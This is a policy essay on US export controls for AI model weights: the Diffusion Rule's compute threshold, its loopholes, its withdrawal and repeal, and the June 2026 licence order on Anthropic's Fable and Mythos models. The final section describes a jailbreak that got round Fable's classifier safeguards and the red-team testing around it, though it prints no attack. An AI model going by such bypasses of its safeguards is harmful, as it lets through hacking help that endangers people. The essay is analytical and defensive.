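A foreign company could also obtain covered weights by paying an American cloud provider for the computing power to train a model. If the customer was a subsidiary inside the United States, the export would happen when the subsidiary sent the finished weights to its parent, not when the provider gave them to the subsidiary.

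BIS added a "red flag", number 28, to its guidance on knowing one's customer. The flag applied when a cloud provider helped to train a covered model for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the United States and the partner countries. The provider was expected to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the provider was expected to apply for a licence before the export or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the flag risked liability for aiding and abetting a violation. The flag did not prohibit the training, so a customer could still train a covered model in the United States and keep it there.

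BIS set stricter limits outside the United States through its chip controls. Buyers in partner countries who received chips under AIA had to agree not to rent them to companies based elsewhere for training covered models. For other countries, BIS planned to cap chip imports between 2025 and 2027 at a total performance equal to about 50,000 advanced chips per country, based on the White House's conversion for small orders. Validated end users had separate quotas. These limits supported the weight control because a laboratory without a large cluster would struggle to train a covered model of its own.

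Validated end users also accepted restrictions on how they used the chips. Without BIS's permission, they could not train a covered model outside the United States and the partner countries, or train one for a customer based elsewhere. They could fine-tune an existing covered model with up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25, enough to adapt it extensively to a new language or industry.

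### Online access and publication

The rule did not restrict using a model through an app or API. BIS confirmed in its conditions for validated end users that these companies could offer API access to covered models and rent out computing power for running models. It said it would prohibit these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. A company in Brazil could therefore use the most capable American model, although it had almost no chance of getting permission to hold a copy of the weights.

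Supplement No. 10 also states that none of its conditions prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code. Together with the exemption in ECCN 4E091, this meant that a laboratory needed a licence to give covered weights to one company in Brazil but could post the same weights on the internet for everyone, including the Chinese military. The control therefore relied on the strong commercial reasons that developers of the most valuable closed models had to keep their weights secret. It would not have stopped a company that decided to give a dangerous model away.

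### Three laboratories and one data centre

Suppose that an American, a Japanese and a Brazilian laboratory each want to put a closed model in a data centre they own in India, which is neither a partner country under the rule nor subject to a US arms embargo. The three models are identical. Each took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and is ahead of any published model. The American laboratory trained its model in the United States, and the other two trained theirs in their own countries on advanced chips subject to the EAR.

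| Laboratory | Why US law applies | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| American | The weights leave the United States | No, if the data centre meets the security conditions |
| Japanese | Controlled chips produced the weights | No, if the data centre meets the security conditions |
| Brazilian | Controlled chips produced the weights | Yes, and BIS would presume denial |

The same worldwide licence requirement applies to all three. The American and Japanese laboratories can use Licence Exception AIA because they receive their own weights, they are based in eligible countries, and India is an eligible location. If one of them had a data centre with weaker security, it would need a licence, and section 742.6(b)(14) would not specify how BIS should review the application.

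The Brazilian laboratory can't use the exception because of where it is based. It needs the US government's permission to move a model that it designed and trained in Brazil, even if neither the weights nor any of its staff have ever been in the United States. Improving its security or moving the data centre to Japan would not make it eligible. It doesn't need a licence to keep the model in Brazil, offer it to Indian customers through an API, or publish the weights.

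The American laboratory could not use AIA to have an Indian company host the model if hosting meant that the company obtained the weights. The regulations don't define when a host obtains a model that it stores for someone else. BIS settled the matter for validated end users, however, by requiring that in a country like India they store covered weights only in facilities that a company from the United States or a partner country owned or operated.

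If the data centre were in China, all three laboratories would need a licence, because licence exception AIA does not cover embargoed countries. BIS would presume denial for the Brazilian laboratory under section 742.6(b)(14). It would also presume denial for the other two, but that presumption appears only in the rule's preamble.

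## Why the rule measured training compute instead of capability

ECCN 4E091 covered models based on the number of operations used to train them and had no test of what they could do. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needed no licence under it, even if the model could help someone build a weapon. This matters for the second premise of the four-step argument, that knowledge of capabilities changes what governments control. The premise could still hold for the Diffusion Rule if officials had learned what models of a certain size could do and based the threshold on that knowledge. They may also have used a compute threshold because they lacked such knowledge.

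### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

Executive Order 14110 had used the same figure as a stopgap since October 2023 to decide which companies had to report on their models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to define the technical conditions for reporting and applied 10^26 until it did. BIS kept the figure in its reporting proposal of September 2024 and used it again for the control on model weights four months later. A reporting threshold can be rough because a company above it only has to answer a survey, but under the Diffusion Rule a company above the same threshold might need a licence, and BIS would review its application with a presumption of denial.

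The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified measuring training compute by calling it a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research finding that models with the same architecture tend to perform better when developers train them with more compute. BIS added that better measures might appear and that it would consider them. It gave separate reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26.

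BIS based the compute threshold partly on the government experts' forecast about the next generation of models. It also thought that controlling smaller models would be ineffective, even though it called their capabilities "concerning", because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered models of that size too. BIS therefore seems to have set the threshold where it thought a control could still work.

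The rule's preamble gives, as its first example of a dangerous model, one trained on chemical or biological sequence data that could help non-experts make weapons. Yet ECCN 4E091 has no equivalent of the executive order's lower threshold for biological models. A developer could train a biological model with almost 1,000 times the compute that triggered a report, and this entry still wouldn't restrict its export. BIS may have thought that too many of these models were already public, but it didn't explain the omission in its overview of the control.

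### The arithmetic, and how many models crossed the line

By BIS's formula of six operations per weight for each training token, a model with 400 billion weights, trained on 42 trillion tokens, comes out almost exactly at the threshold:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, was one of the largest open-weight models of its time. Meta trained its 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A model of that size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

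No known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold, when BIS announced it. Pistillo and Villalobos checked Epoch AI's public database on 30 December 2024 and found no models above 10^26, though about 20 appeared to be above 10^25. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not believe that any existing model met the control's parameters, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. The first was probably xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If no models above the threshold existed when BIS set it, BIS could not have based it on tests of such models.

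There is only a rough estimate of how many models are above the threshold in late 2026. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The largest training run Epoch knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The projection may be too high because it extends a trend that later slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes arguments that developers paused the growth of pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) because they had run out of chips and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

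Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above or below the rule's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, but it labels the figure speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Its table gives no figure for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026.

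### The case for compute

Export law has to classify an item before anyone ships it, and compute suits this well because developers set a compute budget before training starts. A company can therefore know months ahead that it will need a licence or a more secure data centre. It can't know what the model will be able to do until after training and testing, and users may keep finding new abilities later.

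Compute also allows rough forecasts. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as developers add compute and data. Governments could use these to estimate how large an advance was coming and prepare for it. They could also see who was attempting one, since very large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. A high threshold would therefore burden a few rich companies but not ordinary users.

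A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a test result. Results depend on how testers phrase their questions, which tools they give the model and how long they keep trying. A developer that wanted to avoid a licence requirement could simply test less thoroughly. Operations appear in the company's engineering records, and two honest engineers should get similar totals. (The difficulty in estimating Claude Opus 4 comes from Anthropic's silence and would not trouble Anthropic itself.)

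A developer can also apply a compute threshold without showing anyone its weights, data or training methods, and the government can publish the threshold without revealing which abilities worry it or how it tests for them. By contrast, the NSA's capability threshold is secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the framework's coverage among the things that remain unclear.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) accept that governments can measure compute, link it to supply chains and enforce limits on it through licences. They object that these conveniences led officials to treat compute as a measure of danger.

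### How capability can rise without more training compute

Scaling laws predict a model's average error, which is only loosely related to any particular skill. A forecast that the next model will predict text better doesn't show whether it will be able to find a serious flaw in a banking system. Caputo notes that models sometimes develop abilities that nobody predicted from their training.

Developers can also improve a model without spending much more compute on training. Pistillo and Villalobos examined several techniques for doing this as possible loopholes in Executive Order 14110 and the European Union's AI Act. BIS closed some of these loopholes in ECCN 4E091.

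| Technique | Effect, as estimated by Pistillo and Villalobos | Treatment in ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | About 2 percent better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute | Counted in full |
| Reusing an existing model, for example by training a new one on its output (distillation) | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Partly counted |
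| Model expansion, which adds weights to a trained model and continues training | 20 to 76 percent less training compute | Only operations actually performed count |
| Using more compute to answer each question | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute in use | Not counted |

A developer could use distillation to stay under the 10^26-operation threshold while following BIS's counting rules. Suppose it trains a closed model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 10^25 to train a second model, mostly on the first one's output. If generating that output takes little compute, the total is just over 9 × 10^25. At the upper end of the estimated savings, the second model could match one trained from scratch with 10^26 operations, but its weights would not need a licence.

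Reinforcement learning makes the compute count uncertain. A model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The adjustments clearly count as subsequent training, but BIS did not settle whether generating the attempts, which can also take a lot of compute, counts too. One technical note requires developers to count all steps of the training process, while another includes the generation of unpublished data only when it accounts for more than 10 percent of training.

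The largest gap in this measure is inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, so their performance depends partly on how much compute the user has. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 operations could, within limits, perform like one trained with 10^26 if its user spent 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on each answer. One reply is that a thief would need this extra compute for every answer, whereas a stolen larger model could run without it. BIS was also restricting the chips that a thief would need. This reply is convincing if the thief is a small criminal group, but less so if it is a government with its own data centres.

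Pistillo and Villalobos recommend keeping compute thresholds but adjusting the count for each technique, for example by treating a distilled model as if its developer had used up to 10 times as much compute. This would make the threshold a better guide to capability, but less simple. Developers and regulators would have to agree on how much compute each technique had saved, and the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure those savings.

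Small models raise a different objection, since no plausible adjustment would bring them up to 10^26. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analysed more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the number of weights needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Training compute may have fallen by less, because developers can train small models on more data. Puri then simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, and found that ten older data-centre chips, of a type free of export controls, had enough computing power for all of them. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small would do the work well enough. Gupta and Reddie add military examples, including the small models that Ukraine's forces run on modest hardware.

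These dangers are real, but they don't show that BIS set its threshold too high. An export control can't recall small models that are already public, and BIS was mainly concerned with weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking and military use. Puri also found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls, took more compute than any of the simulated campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work. The objection is still a good reason not to assume that a model below the threshold is safe.

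BIS had two aims that called for changing the threshold in opposite directions. To keep a particular ability away from terrorists, it would have to lower the threshold as training methods improved. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in January 2027. To protect the American lead, it would have to raise the threshold to keep up with the compute used for frontier language models, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would therefore become less suited to both aims over time.

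### The open-weight floor

BIS made one exception that let the threshold rise as open-weight models improved. It exempted closed models that were behind the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal one when a better model was free to download.

A foreign laboratory could therefore loosen an American control by publishing a model. If a Chinese developer released the weights of a model better than several closed American ones, those American models could become exempt without any change in US policy. The harm would be limited, because China would already have the better model. But BIS gave up deciding for itself when a given level of capability no longer needed protection.

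By 2026 that level would have been rising quickly. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months, according to Epoch AI's index of model capability. If officials had applied the floor as BIS described it in the preamble, the control would have protected each advance for only about that long.

Comparing models by capability would have been difficult. The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to use "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but BIS did not name the benchmarks or say how to weight them. An average over mathematics, coding and general knowledge could also hide the abilities that BIS feared. For example, a closed model could score below the best open-weight model overall and still be much better at designing a pathogen.

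Officials would then have had to convert the open-weight model's scores into operations, because whether a closed model was exempt depended on its training compute and not on its own scores. This could give the wrong answer in both directions:

- Suppose that matching the best open-weight model would take 3 × 10^26 operations with published methods. A laboratory with secret methods twice as efficient trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26. Its model is more capable than the open-weight one, and it is exempt.
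- Suppose instead that a Chinese laboratory publishes an excellent model along with a method that needs only 5 × 10^25 operations. An American laboratory has a weaker closed model that took 2 × 10^26. Its model still needs a licence, although a better one is free to download.

BIS had reason to expect that models below the compute floor would become more capable, since it wrote in the preamble that secret improvements let closed developers get more capability from the same compute. It made this problem worse by specifying that the floor should not fall as published methods improved. This assured companies that an exempt model would stay exempt, but it also allowed a later laboratory to use better methods to train a much stronger model below the same floor.

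### The limits of controlling published weights

BIS could not easily have avoided using open-weight models as a reference point, because it had almost no power over them. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published technology and software from the regulations, regardless of their capabilities. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this exclusion and a similar exception in US sanctions law both reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

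It is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still treat a restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts view prior restraints with great suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the protection of weights an open question and argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech regardless of the answer.

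Even with clear legal authority, the US government could do little about weights that were already public. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so export controls can work only at other chokepoints. Foreign developers can also publish models that rival restricted American ones. Lawfare reported that Z.ai did so within days of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, marketing GLM-5.2 as a model that any business could download and run itself. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer 2026) argues from such releases that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. But BIS could accept this and still want to keep the best closed models from being stolen, as long as they stayed well ahead of the open ones.

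The exemption for open-weight models has outlasted the rule. The Trump administration left these models out of the process it developed in 2026 for reviewing the risks of frontier models. Tech Policy Press attributes this partly to a campaign that Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, ran after some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models.

### Control without a capability report

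BIS could have enforced the basic weight control without any test results, because it needed to know only how many operations a developer had used to train a model and whether the weights were public. If a company had told BIS that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, could design a dangerous virus, BIS could not have required a licence under ECCN 4E091. It would have had to use another tool, such as an is-informed letter. A company also could not have escaped the control by proving that a model above the threshold was harmless.

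The rule gave evidence of capability a formal role only in the open-weight floor. Officials would not have needed confidential reports for that evidence, because anyone could download and test the models it concerned. The evidence could only have loosened the control, by raising the floor.

For the Diffusion Rule, then, the second premise can be true only of the decision to create a control at all. Confidential reports may have alarmed the officials who made that decision, or informed the experts who predicted what models trained on 10^26 operations would do. But the rule's threshold was a figure already in use, applied to a class of models that did not yet exist, which suggests that no particular finding determined it.

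Gupta and Reddie propose replacing compute thresholds with regularly updated tests of whether a system can cause specific kinds of harm. A test result could then trigger a control directly, which would make the second premise true by design. They argue that the lack of such a standard also made the existing controls easy to bargain away. BIS had not tied the weight control to evidence about any model, so the next administration could abandon it without having to dispute such evidence.

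## Why the rule was withdrawn in May 2025

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which included the control on model weights. It gave reasons for abandoning the rule as a whole, but none specific to model weights. Evidence that models could be dangerous was growing during the same months, so the withdrawal is a hard test of the second premise, that knowledge of capabilities changes what governments control.

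### The announcement

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS had planned to cap these countries' chip imports. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS promised a replacement but, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, gave no timeline for it and did not describe its contents.

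BIS did not mention model weights in the announcement, and neither objection fits the weight control well. Few models had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations by then, and their American developers could have moved them between their own secure data centres without a licence. The security conditions would have been expensive, but only a handful of rich companies would have had to meet them. The weight control did treat companies from second-tier countries worse than others, but hardly any of them could have trained a covered model, and their governments were mainly worried about getting chips.

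BIS could have tried to keep the weight control and drop the rest of the rule, because ECCN 4E091 was a separate entry on the control list with its own licence requirement. Kessler could have told officials to enforce that entry and ignore the chip quotas. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The agenda did not specify which portions.

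The timing suggests that diplomacy and trade mattered more than anything about the models. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. That week, American companies announced large chip sales to Saudi Arabia, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The rule had placed both Gulf countries in its second tier.

### Opponents and defenders

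BIS announced its decision two days before public comments on the rule closed on 15 May. By then the main companies had made their views clear.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had opposed the rule from the start, saying it would manipulate markets and undermine American leadership. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, Nvidia welcomed the withdrawal as a chance to create jobs, build infrastructure and reduce the trade deficit. Lisa Su, the chief executive of its rival AMD, told a Senate committee that she was "happy" about the change. She wanted simple rules that protected American technology while letting allies use it.

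Cloud companies objected most strongly to the quotas. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they couldn't count on getting American chips. He supported the rule's security standards for data centres, though. Oracle had attacked the rule before BIS published it, warning that it would hand business to Chinese competitors.

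The European Commission complained on the day BIS announced the rule. The list of partners left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal and Austria. The Commission argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

AI companies disagreed about the rule. Anthropic defended it in a comment to BIS in April 2025, arguing that limits on chips protected the American lead in AI and that smuggling was a serious problem. It wanted BIS to lower the amount of computing power that buyers in second-tier countries could import without a licence, spend more on enforcement, and let countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments. Nvidia publicly mocked Anthropic's accounts of smuggling, including one of chips packed with live lobsters.

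OpenAI's position was closer to that of the chip makers. In March it proposed keeping the three-tier system but moving more countries into the top tier. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the same Senate committee as Su that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right general aim, though some guardrails should remain.

Nearly all of this argument was about chips. Even Anthropic, which had its own weights to protect, made recommendations only about chips in its comment. One likely reason is that developers of closed models already guarded their weights, so the control mostly required them to do more of what they were doing. Chip makers had no weights of comparable value to sell. Few people therefore strongly opposed the weight control, but nobody was prepared to defend it when the chip quotas were withdrawn.

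### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS announced the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several math and programming tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US export limits.

Opponents of the rule could cite DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Chinese developers were competitive despite the chip controls. If they were, restricting sales to countries like India or Poland would do little to slow China and would give those countries a reason to adopt Chinese models. Nvidia called R1 an excellent advance and stressed that DeepSeek had used chips that complied with the controls.

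Supporters drew the opposite conclusion, that R1 made chips more valuable and controls on them more important. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January that R1 fitted an existing trend of falling training costs. When a method becomes more efficient, a laboratory with more chips can use it to build a better model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given this view some support in a 2024 interview, when he said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

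Neither side's case had much to do with weights, although R1 was relevant to them. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion to process each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the formula of six operations per active weight per token gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a thirtieth of the rule's threshold, and R1's further training added relatively little. An American company could have used the same methods to build an equally capable closed model and sent its weights to China without needing a licence under ECCN 4E091. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, some American capability reached China through ordinary access to a model, which the rule did not restrict.

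R1 was therefore a good reason to doubt that the weight control would protect much. An official who withdrew the control for this reason would have been acting on knowledge of capabilities, as the second premise requires. But BIS did not mention R1 or other open-weight competitors to American models when it announced the withdrawal.

### Evidence of danger in early 2025

Developers were meanwhile reporting more worrying results. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. On 22 May, nine days after BIS announced the withdrawal, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic tightened security against theft of the weights.

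Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 was trained with close to 10^26 operations, so it may have been the kind of model BIS had in mind in January. Anthropic decided that the model's weights needed better protection at almost the same time that the government stopped requiring any. Officials may have known more than the public did, because Commerce had a testing agreement with Anthropic.

The public record does not support two possible defenses of the second premise: that officials trusted developers to protect their own weights, or that confidential tests reassured them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also does not seem to have concluded that advanced models were harmless. In the November 2026 rule that deleted the weight control, BIS warned that such models could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyber-espionage, and it used this danger to justify new controls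 on computing power.

The withdrawal therefore fits the third account, in which commerce and diplomacy determined the policy. Knowledge of dangerous capabilities was not enough to keep this control in place, though such knowledge may still lead to one in other cases. Just Security calls the restriction of Anthropic's models a year later a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

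### The guidance on training models

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a warning about advanced Chinese chips, advice on preventing the diversion of American chips, and a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The warning caused some confusion. BIS at first said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, then softened this to a statement about the "risks" of using them.

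The policy statement came closest to dealing with models. BIS had long required a licence for exports that the seller knew would support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, even if the item otherwise needed no licence, and the statement explained how this applied to AI. A company might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train a model for such purposes on behalf of a customer based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A cloud provider that already had the chips might need a licence before it began such work, and so might an American who helped with the training.

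In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a person's deliberate refusal to look at the facts. Suppose an American company sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia that rents computing power to a Chinese customer. The seller has no reason to apply for a licence under the policy statement if the customer appears to be training a model for online shopping. But if the customer openly advertises its work for Chinese military intelligence, the licence requirement applies even if the seller deliberately avoids reading the advertisement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concludes that the guidance gave companies additional duties to investigate their customers.

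This approach relied on a different kind of knowledge from the four-step argument. An exporter had to know who wanted a model and why, but the model's abilities and training compute did not matter. However, a customer could easily hide its purpose, or train a general model for business and let the military use it later. The statement also did not replace the licence requirement for weights, because it covered the chips and services used in training, not the export of a finished model.

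### Eighteen months on the books

BIS could stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule with an announcement, but it had to publish another rule to repeal it. Until BIS did so, the Diffusion Rule, in effect since 13 January 2025, remained law.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted its decision to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can reject them. Commerce replied that it had only begun the repeal process and had told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

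In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it found that Commerce's refusal to enforce any part of the rule against anyone was itself a rule, which the department had to submit. It cited the department's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". An agency that was only deciding how to use its staff would not expect such an effect. The decision did not force BIS to start enforcing the rule, and BIS continued not to enforce it.

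ECCN 4E091 appears to have stayed on the control list. GAO found the licence requirement for weights still in the regulations on 17 April 2026, along with the red flag for cloud providers, which refers to ECCN 4E091 by number. In 2026, Tech Policy Press described the entry as existing but unenforced. The Harvard Law Review blog essay treated it as gone because BIS had "rescinded" the rule in May 2025. GAO's account is more reliable because Commerce confirmed to GAO that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

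The difference mattered to companies with covered weights, because an American laboratory that stored such a model abroad after 15 January 2026 without meeting the security conditions would formally have needed a licence. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. The firm thought companies could argue they had relied on BIS's announcement. A prosecution was therefore unlikely, but a cautious company still had to consider that a new administration might bring one.

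Non-enforcement also caused uncertainty about chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that non-enforcement may have let Chinese companies buy advanced Nvidia chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence, though Trump officials disputed that a gap had existed. BIS clarified on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS told exporters that the informal withdrawal had left the earlier regulations in place.

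BIS did not repeal the Diffusion Rule until 19 November 2026, when it published the repeal in its rule on remote access to chips. It had sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February, withdrawn the draft about two weeks later, and then planned to finish by the end of September. Morrison Foerster confirms that the November rule removed ECCN 4E091. BIS kept some parts of the Diffusion Rule that it still found useful, including the worldwide reach of US law over certain chips made abroad. It mentioned neither the Diffusion Rule nor model weights in its press release.

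## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

On 12 June 2026, while BIS was still declining to enforce its control on model weights, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use two of its models. Commerce acted about a day after another company warned officials of a weakness in one model's safeguards. No other control in this history followed information about a particular model so closely. But officials had helped test the model before its release, and some reportedly wanted restrictions before the warning.

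### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that lets trusted partners find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

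Fable's hacking ability was publicly known. Anthropic had announced an earlier Mythos model in April and had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Officials therefore didn't need a confidential report to learn roughly what Fable could do without its safeguards, but they did have to judge whether the safeguards would hold.

A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class, such as most hacking tasks. Anthropic warned at the launch that it probably could not make any model resist every jailbreak. It aimed to ensure that narrow jailbreaks would be of little use to an attacker and that a universal one would take a great deal of work to find.

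The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said that the testing, which also involved private firms and its own staff, took thousands of hours and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

It is less clear whether the government approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials the launch date several times and they had not objected. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said Anthropic had received the government's approval. Both claims come from Anthropic's side.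 The executive order of 2 June gave officials no power to require approval, so their silence may have meant only that they had no formal way to object.

### Who warned the government

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, raised the alarm. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed for Fortune how the warning reached the government. Amazon researchers who were testing Fable that week found a jailbreak, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-assisted attacks posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all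 frontier models, including other developers'.

This account rests on two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. It did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether they had their own evidence or whether any competed with Anthropic.

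Accounts of the next day conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic must apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including any deemed export. The requirement applied to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they were, including some of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick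 threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Lutnick's order did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for all users worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, gave the government's case the next day. He wrote that officials had learned of the jailbreak from a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, and had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, saying the jailbreak was not a serious risk. Sacks said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

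Officials also told Axios that they had singled out Anthropic because they believed no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration too. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the affair.

This argument has some merit. Anthropic had said publicly for two months that Mythos was too dangerous to release. If a jailbreak did give the public Mythos's abilities, a week's delay could have caused serious harm, and officials had no obligation to take the developer's word that it did not.

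Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that nothing in Amazon's report required Mythos-level ability. After the shutdown, it gave the same problems to weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the software flaws described in the report. Amazon's researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

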